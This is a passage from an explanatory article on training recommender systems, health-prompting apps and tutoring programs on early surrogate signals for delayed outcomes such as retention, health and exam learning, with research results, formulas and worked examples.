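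In live experiments, the variety reward increased both a measure of overall enjoyment and a measure meant to predict long-term visiting frequency. Both gains grew during the experiment. The homepage reward increased visiting frequency, mainly among people who had rarely visited before. This is good evidence that the signals helped bring people back, though the experiments did not repeat the original five-month measurement. The homepage result is less surprising, because rewarding quick returns would be expected to increase visits.

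### Training on the next visit

Another option is to reward the return visit itself. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has more than 400 million daily users, according to *SaFRO* (2026). In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023), Cai, Zuo and colleagues trained part of Kuaishou's recommender to shorten the time between sessions.

Other models predict whether a person will watch, like, share or comment on each video, and the policy chooses eight weights for combining those predictions into a ranking. The policy is trained to reduce the time people spend away between sessions. That time can be measured only when the person returns, and the training signal is zero until then. A value function estimates how each choice of weights affects the time away after the current session and later ones.

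Cai and colleagues dealt separately with noise, differences between people, and delay:

- **Noise.** They divided the actual time away by a prediction of it, so that the policy gets less credit for returns that were likely anyway.
- **Differences between people.** They trained separate policies for very active and less active users, because the very active return quickly whatever the app shows them.
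- **Delay.** The result arrives hours or days later, by which time the policy has changed. They gave less influence to records that the current policy would have been unlikely to produce.

The system was built to optimise return visits, but its reward also included immediate reactions, such as watch time and likes, because one result per session gave the policy too little to learn from.

In a live test, people using the new system opened the app 0.45% more often after 100 days than the comparison group. Daily users rose by 0.2% and next-day returns by 0.053%. Gains of this size are typical for retention, the share of users who come back. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a 0.021% increase in weekly retention at Kuaishou and calls even 0.02% highly significant. *ConAlign* (2026), also from Kuaishou, reports a 0.069%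 gain in daily users and describes retention on mature platforms as "notoriously difficult to improve".

If 70% of people return the next day, a relative increase of 0.053% is 0.037 percentage points, or about 0.0008 SD. By Lehr's rule, detecting it from a single day's visits would take about 24 million people per group. Background changes in the return rate are far larger. *AURO* (2023) found that on one popular short-video platform, the chance of returning the next day was about 70% in one week and 81% in the next. Such swings don't affect a comparison of two groups in the same week, but a policy that learns from raw return times could be rewarded for a rise that its recommendations didn't cause.

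Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, tried a different way to assign credit. A person or a program compares two users' histories and prefers the one in which activity increases. The researchers use many such comparisons to train a reward model that scores each recommendation, so that the preferred history has the higher total. The recommender then gets feedback at each step. But the comparisons show only which history was better, so the reward model has to infer which recommendations made it better.

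### Adding what users say

All these rewards depend on what people do. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used survey ratings. A Google platform asked users to rate an item they had recently watched or read from 1 to 5. Only about 2% responded, and there were thousands of unrated interactions for each rated one. The researchers trained a model on the ratings to predict the probability that a user was satisfied with an item. They multiplied the usual reward for engagement by that probability, and set the reward to zero if that probability was below 0.75.

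Over more than a month, engagement that a separate model classed as satisfying rose by 0.23%, and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Users also dismissed 3% fewer recommendations, although the training had not used dismissals. When the researchers multiplied by the probability without applying the cut-off, unsatisfying engagement still fell, but satisfying engagement did not clearly rise.

The ratings contained information that behaviour did not. In more than two million rated interactions, people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently. A rating given soon after watching is still an immediate reaction, though. It can correct for videos that people watch and dislike, but it can't show that someone who enjoyed every video later regretted how they spent the evening.

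### When a good predictor gives the wrong answer

Topic variety, quick returns and predicted ratings are all surrogates, meaning earlier measurements used in place of a delayed outcome because they seem to predict it. Medical researchers have studied surrogates for decades, since a drug trial that waits for deaths can take years. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid one: once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a person received must tell you nothing more about the outcome. In symbols, with treatment $A$, surrogate $S$ and outcome $Y$:

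$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, explain that using an early surrogate in place of a late outcome requires two conditions. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and no unmeasured factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome.

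A single surrogate rarely captures the entire effect, so Athey and colleagues proposed combining many into a surrogate index. An analyst uses old records to build a model that predicts the late outcome from a set of early measurements. In a new experiment, the analyst applies the model to everyone in both groups as soon as the early measurements are in. The difference between the groups' average predictions estimates the late effect. Adding more measurements makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect, but unmeasured factors can still influence both the surrogates and the outcome.

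Bibaut and colleagues give the example of a subscription streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so estimates from old records overstate how much extra viewing helps to retain subscribers.

The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose half of a service's subscribers are settled and half are wavering, but the service can't tell which are which. A new recommender leads settled subscribers to watch more and wavering ones to watch slightly less:

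| Subscribers | Monthly hours before | Monthly hours after | Share who stay before | Share who stay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 20 | 24 | 90% | 90% |
| Wavering | 5 | 4 | 60% | 55% |
| Average | 12.5 | 14 | 75% | 72.5% |

In the old records, people who watch 15 more hours are 30 percentage points more likely to stay, or 2 points per hour. The new recommender raises average viewing by 1.5 hours, so the surrogate predicts that retention will rise by 3 points. Instead, retention falls by 2.5 points. Viewing time was a good predictor of who would stay, but the extra hours went to people who would have stayed anyway.

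A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for irregular heartbeats, which are associated with death from heart disease. The drug reduced irregular heartbeats, and regulators approved it, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths. A treatment can also do harm through a mechanism that doesn't involve the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a long-term risk of lethal toxicity, which can cancel the benefit that the surrogate predicts.

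In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities largely agreed that early results are rarely reversed later. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. These comparisons mostly use early values of a measure, such as viewing, to predict later values of the same measure, which is much easier than predicting a different one.

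The reversals that do occur tend to involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking for a random group of users, including a rule against clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had passed that of the comparison group. In both cases, a recommender trained on the early numbers would have learned to favor low-quality content.

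### Why optimisation weakens a surrogate

A surrogate that works well for judging occasional changes can fail when a system trains on it. One cause is that the system selects for high scores, which can come from error as well as from true effects. Suppose each recommendation's surrogate score is its true long-term effect plus an unrelated error that varies just as much. The score and the true effect then have a correlation of about 0.7, which is high for this kind of data. If the system chooses the highest-scoring of 100 recommendations, on average half of that recommendation's apparent advantage will be error, and choosing from more recommendations increases the amount of error.

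Training can also change why the signal correlates with the outcome. People who watch videos on many topics may visit often because they are curious or have time to spare. A recommender rewarded for unfamiliar topics can increase variety among people with neither trait, but the old records don't guarantee that they will visit more as a result. Wang, Sharma and colleagues argue that a signal is more likely to be a cause if it predicts well across many random resamples of their users. But resampling the same people reproduces the same hidden differences, so the researchers' live experiments are much stronger evidence.

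In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) found that such signals can easily mislead at Pinterest, where people browse and save images. In one analysis, clicking on images and looking briefly at many topics each predicted that infrequent users would become more active. When the researchers controlled for how many images each person had seen, both signals predicted the opposite. Saving images and exploring topics in depth still predicted more activity.

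Pinterest then trained the recommender to avoid images that people opened and closed within a second. Overall results improved, and Pinterest launched the change. Longer measurement showed that less active users were visiting less. These users often decided within half a second whether an image interested them, so the penalty had counted some of their useful views as failures. Pinterest shortened the limit to half a second for this group, and visits trended upward for both groups in a month-long test.

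Pinterest discovered the problem because it kept measuring the late outcome after the early ones looked good. A platform can build this check into training by leaving a random group of users on a system trained with the old reward. Once the late results arrive, it keeps the surrogate only if users of the system trained on it have done better than this group. It can also refit the surrogate to the new records, because users and content change. Spotify's filter does some of this updating automatically, as every listener's sixty-day total eventually replaces the forecast.

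*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes such a check for a subscription business. The researchers trained one policy on a surrogate index, another on revenue from the first one to six months, and a third on actual revenue over 18 months, once that was known. The policy based on the index performed about as well as the one based on actual 18-month revenue, although the comparison was imprecise. The policy based on early revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice.

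A platform with many past randomised experiments can also guard against a bad surrogate with a method from Bibaut and colleagues. It estimates the link between surrogate and outcome from the changes the experiments caused in each, instead of from differences between people. In the streaming example, past experiments could show that extra hours don't retain heavy viewers, while lost hours drive away light viewers. But according to Sigerson and colleagues, this requires a large and varied collection of long experiments, which few platforms have. They also warn that checks against the late outcome often cannot reliably detect a bad surrogate, partly because there are few long experiments. A check can also come too early. In the Facebook case, a check after a month would have approved the change.

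### What return visits leave out

Return visits are one of the easiest delayed outcomes to learn from. The app records them for everyone at no extra cost, and the first results arrive within a day. Kuaishou could detect an effect of 0.0008 standard deviations because it has hundreds of millions of visitors. If only 2% of people answered a wellbeing questionnaire, a platform would have to send it to 1.2 billion people per group to detect an effect that small.

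A return visit is close to what a company wants, since its income depends on visits, but it is another surrogate for the user's wellbeing. Wang, Sharma and colleagues write that as people's experience improves, "we imagine users will return to the platform more often". This assumption is plausible when people can easily leave and bad recommendations are the main reason they do. But people also open an app from habit, boredom or worry. And if someone watches a repair video, fixes the tap and stays away for a week, that counts as a loss even though the video helped.

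More data on visits cannot correct this, because the records don't show why people came back or stayed away. A platform would have to randomly assign some users a recommender trained on return visits and compare their wellbeing with that of users without it. The experiments at Google, Kuaishou and Pinterest measured visits, viewing and ratings, so they show that a system can learn to bring people back, but not whether those people are better off as a result.

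## Health apps: learning from a few hundred decisions per person

A trial of a health app may have fewer than a hundred participants, whereas Kuaishou has hundreds of millions of users. The statistician Susan Murphy, now at Harvard University, and her colleagues have used reinforcement learning in trials this small. Their HeartSteps app prompts people to walk, and their Oralytics app prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Both apps are meant to improve long-term health, but their algorithms learn from what a person does within minutes or hours of a prompt.

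### Randomising the same person hundreds of times

HeartSteps began with a **micro-randomised trial**, an experiment that randomises each person many times instead of once. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) explains the design. Participants wore a step-counting wristband. Five times a day, from the morning commute to after dinner, the phone app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion to be active. The researchers planned a 40% chance of sending one each time, or two a day on average. Five random decisions a day over 42 days gives 210 per person.

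An ordinary randomised trial can show whether a whole app works, but not which prompts helped or when. A micro-randomised trial compares the time just after a prompt with times when the app sent nothing by chance, both between people and within the same person. Klasnja and colleagues call a prompt's quick result, such as steps in the next hour, its proximal outcome. The distal outcome is the whole app's goal, which for HeartSteps is sustaining 150 minutes of moderate activity a week.

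Randomising each person repeatedly greatly reduces the number of people a trial needs. Suppose a suggestion raises the next step count by 0.1 of its moment-to-moment standard deviation. By Lehr's rule, detecting this takes 1,600 moments with a suggestion and 1,600 without. If the moments are roughly independent, 16 people supply that many in six weeks, while a trial that measured each person once would need 3,200 people. Most of the credit-assignment problem also disappears, because every decision has its own result. But the method works best for effects that appear soon after the suggestion.

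In the first HeartSteps trial, which followed 44 adults for six weeks, the effect of suggestions to walk faded quickly. At the start, a suggestion added 271 steps in the next half hour, more than doubling the count. Averaged over the six weeks, the gain was only 59 steps, or 24%. A likely reason is habituation, meaning that people respond less to a kind of message they have seen many times.

### From random prompts to learned ones

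The next version of HeartSteps used reinforcement learning to decide when to send a suggestion. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes this version, which was designed for people with mildly raised blood pressure. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the reward for Oralytics, which gets its data from an electric toothbrush.

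| | HeartSteps, second version | Oralytics, first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 91 | 79 |
| Decisions per day | 5 | 2 |
| Length | 90 days | 70 days |
| Decisions per person | 450 | 140 |
| Reward | Logarithm of steps in the next 30 minutes | Brushing quality, minus a charge for frequent prompts |
| Distant outcome | Lasting physical activity | Less dental disease |

The logarithm makes a rise from 100 to 200 steps count as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. Brushing quality is the number of seconds a person brushes, minus the seconds in which they press too hard, capped at 180. The cap removes any reward for getting people to brush for too long.

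Both systems use versions of Thompson sampling, so they set the chance of sending a prompt to the estimated probability that it is better than no prompt. Liao and colleagues kept this chance between 10% and 80% in HeartSteps so that the system would keep experimenting and researchers could analyse the data afterwards.

### Charging a prompt for later fatigue

A prompt rarely makes someone walk less in the next half hour. Its harm comes later, when the person gets annoyed or stops noticing the prompts. An algorithm that counted only the next half hour would therefore send too many prompts.

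HeartSteps keeps track of recent prompting with a number called the **dosage**, written $X$. At each decision time the dosage shrinks by 5%, and it rises by 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the previous decision time:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \mathbf{1}[\text{suggestion sent}]$$

One suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in just under three days. If the person got a suggestion every time, the dosage would level off at 20.

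The algorithm then compares the immediate effect of a suggestion with a threshold $\eta$, which represents its later cost at the current dosage $x$:

$$P(\text{send}) = P\big(\text{immediate effect} > \eta(x)\big), \qquad \eta(x) = \gamma\,\big[H(x,\text{no prompt}) - H(x,\text{prompt})\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $H$ is a value function for the rewards after the current one. To learn $H$ from little data, Liao and colleagues assume that a suggestion affects the future only through the dosage. This assumption reduces noise, but the algorithm then gives a suggestion no separate credit for helping someone start a walking habit.

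Suppose the algorithm estimates that a suggestion would raise steps in the next half hour by about 10%, which is 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, with an uncertainty (SD) of 0.05. Suppose also that each unit of dosage lowers the reward at every later decision time by 0.02, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The suggestion adds 1 to the dosage at the next decision time, 0.95 at the one after, and so on. Its later cost is therefore:

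$$\eta = 0.02\times\big(0.9 + 0.9^2\times 0.95 + 0.9^3\times 0.95^2 + \dots\big) = \frac{0.02\times 0.9}{1-0.9\times 0.95} \approx 0.124$$

Without the threshold, the algorithm would calculate a 98% probability that the suggestion helps and would send it with the maximum probability of 80%. With the threshold, the probability of sending it falls to about 31%, so the app will usually withhold the suggestion, although sending it would be better for the next half hour.

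Oralytics puts the charge directly into the reward. Trella and colleagues expected too little data, and too much noise, to learn how each prompt changes a person's later responses. They worked with dental and behavioural experts to write a simple rule instead. The reward is $R = Q - C$, where $Q$ is the brushing quality after the decision. The charge $C$ is zero if the app sends no prompt, and otherwise:

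$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbf{1}[\bar B > 111]\;\mathbf{1}[\bar A > 0.5] \;+\; \xi_2\,\mathbf{1}[\bar A > 0.8]$$

$\bar B$ is the person's average brushing quality over the past 14 decisions, and $\bar A$ is the share of those decisions at which the app sent a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent decisions. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A prompt to someone who already brushes well therefore incurs the penalty $\xi_1$ once they have received prompts about half the time. A prompt to anyone who has received them more than 80% of the time incurs the penalty $\xi_2$.

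For example, suppose someone averages 115 seconds and got prompts at the last six decisions but at none of the eight before. Recent decisions have more weight, so $\bar A$ is 0.56. (The same six prompts at the start of the week would have given 0.31.) If the person would brush for 121 good seconds with another prompt and 115 without, and $\xi_1$ is 10 seconds, the reward is 111 (121 − 10) with the prompt and 115 without. The algorithm therefore learns not to prompt in this situation.

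Trella and colleagues tuned the penalties in simulations and judged the results by brushing quality alone. The brushing records behind those simulations came from people who had never received prompts, so the designers had to assume how strong the fatigue would be. The HeartSteps designers had better evidence because they could estimate the effect of dosage from the first trial.

### Learning while people change

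People's activity also changes for reasons unrelated to the app's suggestions. Someone may start walking to work, for example. HeartSteps handles this by learning from the difference in step counts between moments with and without a suggestion, after adjusting for how likely a suggestion was. If the person walks more at all times, that difference stays the same.

This adjustment doesn't solve the problem if the effect of the suggestions changes. The dosage captures fatigue from recent prompting, but not a general loss of interest over three months. An algorithm can give old data less weight, but this makes its estimates noisier. Neither HeartSteps nor Oralytics does this when it updates its estimates, so results from the first week count as much as results from the latest week.

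Suppose the benefit of a suggestion falls steadily from 100 steps to zero over 90 days. If all days count equally, the estimate on the last day is 50 steps. If the weight of old data halves every two weeks, the estimate is about 21 steps, much closer to the true value of zero. But 450 decisions then provide only as much information as about 200 equally weighted ones, which raises the standard error by about 50%.

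HeartSteps can tolerate little extra noise because it learns separately for each user. It starts from a prior based on 37 participants in the first trial and gradually adjusts it. Suppose the prior for the effect of a suggestion has an SD of 0.1, the noise in each reward has an SD of 1, and the app sends suggestions half the time. After a week, the user's own data have a weight of 8% in the estimate and the prior has 92%. The user's data outweigh the prior only near the end of the trial, reaching 53% after 90 days.

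Oralytics instead pools everyone's data in one model, which it updates every Sunday. New participants benefit at once from what the algorithm has learned from earlier ones, but two people in the same recorded situation get the same treatment even if they respond differently. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared pooling with a separate model for each person in simulations built from the trial data. Pooling did slightly better, with average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds compared with 69.4 for separate models.

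Using data from an earlier trial is also a kind of pooling, with a similar risk. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, warn that lessons from one deployment may not transfer to the next, because participants, technology and social conditions change. One of their examples is a third system, MiWaves, which decides twice a day whether to send young adults a prompt to help them reduce their cannabis use.

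### Personalisation or chance?

An algorithm that learns from few, noisy results can appear to have learned what suits a person when the pattern it found was only chance. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in the second version of HeartSteps. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, at least 90% of the algorithm's forecasts gave the same answer on whether a suggestion would help, a sign that it may have learned how that person responds to suggestions.

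The researchers then ran the algorithm on 500 simulated trials of the same users, in which suggestions had no effect. In about a fifth of these trials, at least as many users appeared to have a consistent response, so the total of 18 is weak evidence. The direction of the forecasts is stronger evidence, because the algorithm had forecast that suggestions nearly always help 17 of the 18 users, and no simulated trial produced that many. When Ghosh and colleagues looked at each person separately, they found that chance was an unlikely explanation for 13 of the 18 and a plausible one for the other five.

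They also tested whether the algorithm had learned when to send suggestions. For 39 of 60 users, its forecasts consistently depended on how much the person's walking at that time of day had varied over the past week, far more users than in any simulation without such a link. The person's location also seemed to matter, though only 12 users had enough data for that test. How much people used the app did not seem to matter, though the designers had expected it to.

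Trella and colleagues ran a similar test of Oralytics in 16 situations. The algorithm had learned that prompts help in the evening if someone has brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that they don't help in the morning if someone brushes almost ideally, has received several prompts and opened the app the day before. Both findings held up in the test. The algorithm also seemed to have learned that prompts help poor brushers in the morning after several recent prompts, but the simulations produced much the same pattern by chance.

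These tests can show that an algorithm learned something real about its users, but not that it made them walk or brush more. Showing an effect on behavior requires a comparison group, such as people who get prompts at random. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), all participants in the first Oralytics trial received the same system.

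### Prompts that came too late

*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem with the first Oralytics trial. The app timed its prompts by the usual brushing times participants gave before the trial, and never updated those times. On 47.6% of the 1,808 mornings or evenings when a participant both received a prompt and brushed, they had brushed before the prompt arrived.

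Some people's brushing times drifted over the ten weeks, others' varied from day to day, and some had never brushed at the times they gave. The late prompts also made learning harder. If they had no effect, they nearly halved the average effect of a prompt in these cases, so detecting it would take almost four times as much data.

A second trial, still running in 2026, predicts each person's brushing time from their past behaviour. It sends the prompt before the predicted time, and earlier still when the prediction is less certain. Gullapalli and colleagues report early results for 20 people. When people brushed, the adapted time fell within the preceding three hours in 58.8% of cases, compared with 48.8% for the times people had given. Better-timed prompts may or may not lead to better brushing, and the method helps little when someone's routine is erratic.

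The second trial no longer uses learning to decide whether to send a prompt. Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes reinforcement learning that adjusts the timing, frequency and content of prompts. But according to Gullapalli and colleagues, the app sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 50% and adapts only the timing.

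### Why the reward is not health itself

If HeartSteps had used blood pressure after 90 days as its reward, it would have had one reward for each person's 450 decisions, or 91 rewards in total. By Lehr's rule, comparing two groups of about 45 people can detect a difference between whole policies only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. The effect of a single suggestion would be far too small to detect. The measurements would also arrive too late to help the people measured. Liao and colleagues note that longer horizons make learning noisier and slower, and that users of health apps quickly lose interest.

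Missing data can be a problem in longer trials. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes HeartSteps II, a separate trial that randomised suggestions for a year and asked participants to wear a tracker for at least ten hours a day. A later analysis, *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, modelled ten participants, chosen partly because less than 40% of their key data was missing.

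Researchers can train on health measurements without waiting for them if they use existing records. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses months of step counts and repeated measurements of markers for heart and metabolic disease to train a method that recommends how a person should distribute their daily steps over a period. However, nobody assigned those step counts at random, and people may walk less because they are already ill. The researchers tested the method in simulations, not by giving its recommendations to people.

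HeartSteps and Oralytics use surrogates that are close to the health behaviour itself. Oralytics rewards good brushing, and more of it is very likely to help, since dentists recommend two minutes twice a day. HeartSteps rewards steps in the next half hour, which is a weaker surrogate because a suggestion may only move a walk from the evening to the afternoon. The reward would count the afternoon steps in full even if the day's total stayed the same.

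Time spent in the app would be a much worse reward. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 people to use an exercise app with or without a coach based on a language model. Over four weeks, people with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app, and they reported more enjoyment and stronger beliefs in the benefits of exercise. They were not clearly more active than the other group, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate advantage. An algorithm rewarded for time in the app would have strongly favoured the coach.

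The second Oralytics trial will judge the whole system mainly by a delayed outcome, the change in how often and how long people brush over 19 weeks. According to Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, the trial is due to enrol 230 people and finish in September 2027. If half of them receive the prompts, a simple comparison of the two groups could detect a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations.

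## Tutoring systems: learning measured by a later test

A test can measure learning more accurately than a questionnaire can measure wellbeing, because test questions have right answers and an outsider can mark them. Test results can also contradict practice results. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) describes an experiment at a Turkish high school where students with an AI assistant did better in practice but worse on the exam that followed.

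Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on exercises, and then they sat an exam without books, notes or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled one of the exercises. One group of classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with teachers' solutions, lists of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the full answer.

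The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores, here out of 100 and adjusted for previous grades:

| | Practice | Exam | How students thought they did on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 | (comparison group) |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 | About the same |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 | Better |

Compared with the textbook group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17% (about 0.2 standard deviations). GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. A developer who used practice scores as the reward would have preferred GPT Base to no assistant, even though it left students less able to solve the problems on their own.

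Asking the students would not have corrected this mistake. In a survey after each exam, GPT Base users did not report learning less than the textbook group, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. GPT Base users were also willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time than the textbook group in return for the assistant's help, and GPT Tutor users almost four more.

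Copying probably caused the harm. Students most often asked GPT Base for the answer or pasted in the question. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam questions, so students seem to have copied its answers without following the reasoning.

The delay in this experiment was only minutes, so an immediate measure can mislead even when the true outcome is less than an hour away. The experiment doesn't show how much the students remembered later. Dolan (2026) also notes in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* that the experiment covered one subject at one school while chatbots were still new.

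### Choosing the next exercise

Bastani and colleagues used the exam to compare tutors with human-written instructions. Researchers have also tried for decades to make tutoring programs learn their own policies, usually for choosing the next exercise or activity. In *Where's The Reward?*, Doroudi traces the idea to the engineer Ronald Howard and his student Richard Smallwood in the 1960s. Smallwood's work on teaching machines prompted Edward Sondik to study a general framework for making decisions when the true state is hidden, which some tutoring algorithms still use.

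Doroudi found 27 studies that compared a learned policy with another way of ordering instruction. The learned policy did significantly better in 14 of them. Two more found a benefit for students below the median, two found that the policy beat some alternatives but not all, and nine found no significant difference.

Counting the successes makes the results look better than they are. Seven of the successful studies compared the learned policy only with a random order or another learned policy, so they don't show that it would beat a sensible order chosen by a teacher. Only three of the studies that found no difference used such weak comparisons. Nine of the successful studies taught simple concepts or paired items, such as words and their translations, and psychologists already understand fairly well how people learn these. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped most where researchers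 could start from a good model of how people learn the material.

### Knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing is a running estimate of what a student knows, which the program revises after every answer. The student's knowledge is hidden, since a right answer may be a lucky guess and a wrong one a careless slip. The popular version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either learned or not learned. If $p$ is the probability that the student has learned the skill, $s$ the probability of a slip and $g$ the probability of a correct guess, then a correct answer changes the estimate to:

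$$P(\text{learned} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)\,g}$$

The program then allows for the chance that the exercise itself taught the skill.

Suppose a student has a 40% chance of knowing how to add fractions. Students who know the skill slip and answer wrongly 10% of the time, those who don't know it guess correctly 20% of the time, and one exercise teaches it to 15% of those who lack it. A correct answer raises the estimated chance that the student knows the skill to 75%, and accounting for possible learning from the exercise raises it to 79%. A wrong answer lowers the estimate to 8%, and accounting for learning raises it to 22%.

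Most of that change comes from finding out what the student already knew, so the tutor should not get credit for it. Averaged over right and wrong answers, the estimate rises from 40% to 49%, because 15% of the 60% who didn't know the skill have now learned it. Students who know the skill answer a test question correctly 90% of the time and the others 20% of the time, so the exercise adds 0.09 × 70, or about 6 percentage points, to the expected score on a later fractions question. If the estimate had already been 95%, the same exercise would have added only half a point, and the tutor should move on.

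The model thus serves as a value function for the later test. A developer can fit its parameters to past students' answers and check its predictions against their test results. The tutor can then estimate how much each exercise would benefit a new student without waiting for the test. This works because the model assumes that an exercise affects only the skill it practises, much as Spotify assumes that a recommendation affects only one show.

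### A five-month trial in Taipei

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a richer form of knowledge tracing in a five-month Python course at ten high schools. All students had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which used GPT-4o and withheld answers until a student had made an effort. The researchers randomly assigned each student to the usual fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, or to an algorithm that chose the difficulty of the next problem.

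Bayesian knowledge tracing would have failed here. Students had to solve each problem before continuing, so everyone was right in the end. Hardly anyone was right on the first try, because of typing and syntax errors. The algorithm instead used the number of serious attempts, which a language model counted from successive versions of the student's code, ignoring formatting changes.

The algorithm assumes that the expected number of attempts on a standard problem, $E$, falls towards a minimum $c$ as the student practises:

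$$E_{\text{next}} = c + (E - c)\,e^{-\tau(1.2 + a)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the student's learning speed, and $a$ is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). The model assumes that harder problems teach more.

Suppose a student starts at 5 expected attempts, has a minimum of 1, and gets a medium problem ($a = 1$). $E$ falls to 3.6 for a slow learner ($\tau = 0.2$) and to 2.3 for a fast learner ($\tau = 0.5$). Adjusted for difficulty, the expected number of serious attempts on this problem is 6.4 for the slow learner and 4.2 for the fast one. The student needs 3, a result about 2.6 times as likely for the fast learner. If the two possibilities were equally likely before, the algorithm now assigns a 72% probability to the student being a fast learner.

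The reward was 1 when a problem's difficulty matched the student's estimated skill and fell by 0.25 for each level of mismatch. The researchers set the matching rule by hand, using teaching expertise and a pilot study. In the example, the rule calls for a hard problem if the student learns fast and an easy one otherwise. The expected reward is 0.86 for a hard problem, 0.75 for a medium one and 0.64 for an easy one. The actual algorithm also simulated the next ten problems before choosing one.

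The final exam was not part of the reward. Students took it on paper, without AI or other digital devices, and those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher. Each student typically had 15 homework problems in each of ten modules, or about 150 choices in total. Like the chat assistant's monthly questionnaire, a single final score could show whether the whole policy worked but gave far too little information about any one choice, so the algorithm relied on its estimate of the student's skill.

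This is good evidence from a realistic comparison, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Detecting an effect of 0.15 SD takes about 710 students per group by Lehr's rule, but the analysis covered 770 in total. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. The gain was 0.22 SD for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. Two of the studies that Doroudi counted showed a similar pattern, and so did *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2024).

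Students given the adaptive sequence solved about as many problems as the others but spent more time on the platform. In a statistical analysis, the extra time accounted for almost all of the gain. Chung and colleagues caution that this link may not be causal, since they did not assign study time at random. Using time as the reward would also be risky, because a tutor could increase it by choosing confusing problems.

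### Practising on simulated students

A tutor built on a language model also has to choose its words, so it has far more options than four levels of difficulty. For maths and programming answers, developers can often use a verifier, which *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) defines as an external procedure for deciding whether a solution is correct. No verifier can immediately check whether an explanation will help a student next month. Several recent projects therefore train the tutor on simulated students.

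*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trains a tutor in conversations with a language model that plays the student. Half the conversations begin with the simulated student's attempt at a problem, which may be right, wrong or partly right. In the other half, the tutor begins by asking for a solution. Before it replies, the tutor can write a plan that the simulated student doesn't see.

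*PEARL* (2026) also uses simulated students, but its reward comes from a judge model that scores the whole dialogue after each conversation on several aspects of teaching. This rewards the tutor for guiding the student step by step as well as for being correct. The scores depend on the judge's criteria for good teaching, and may not match how much a student later remembers.

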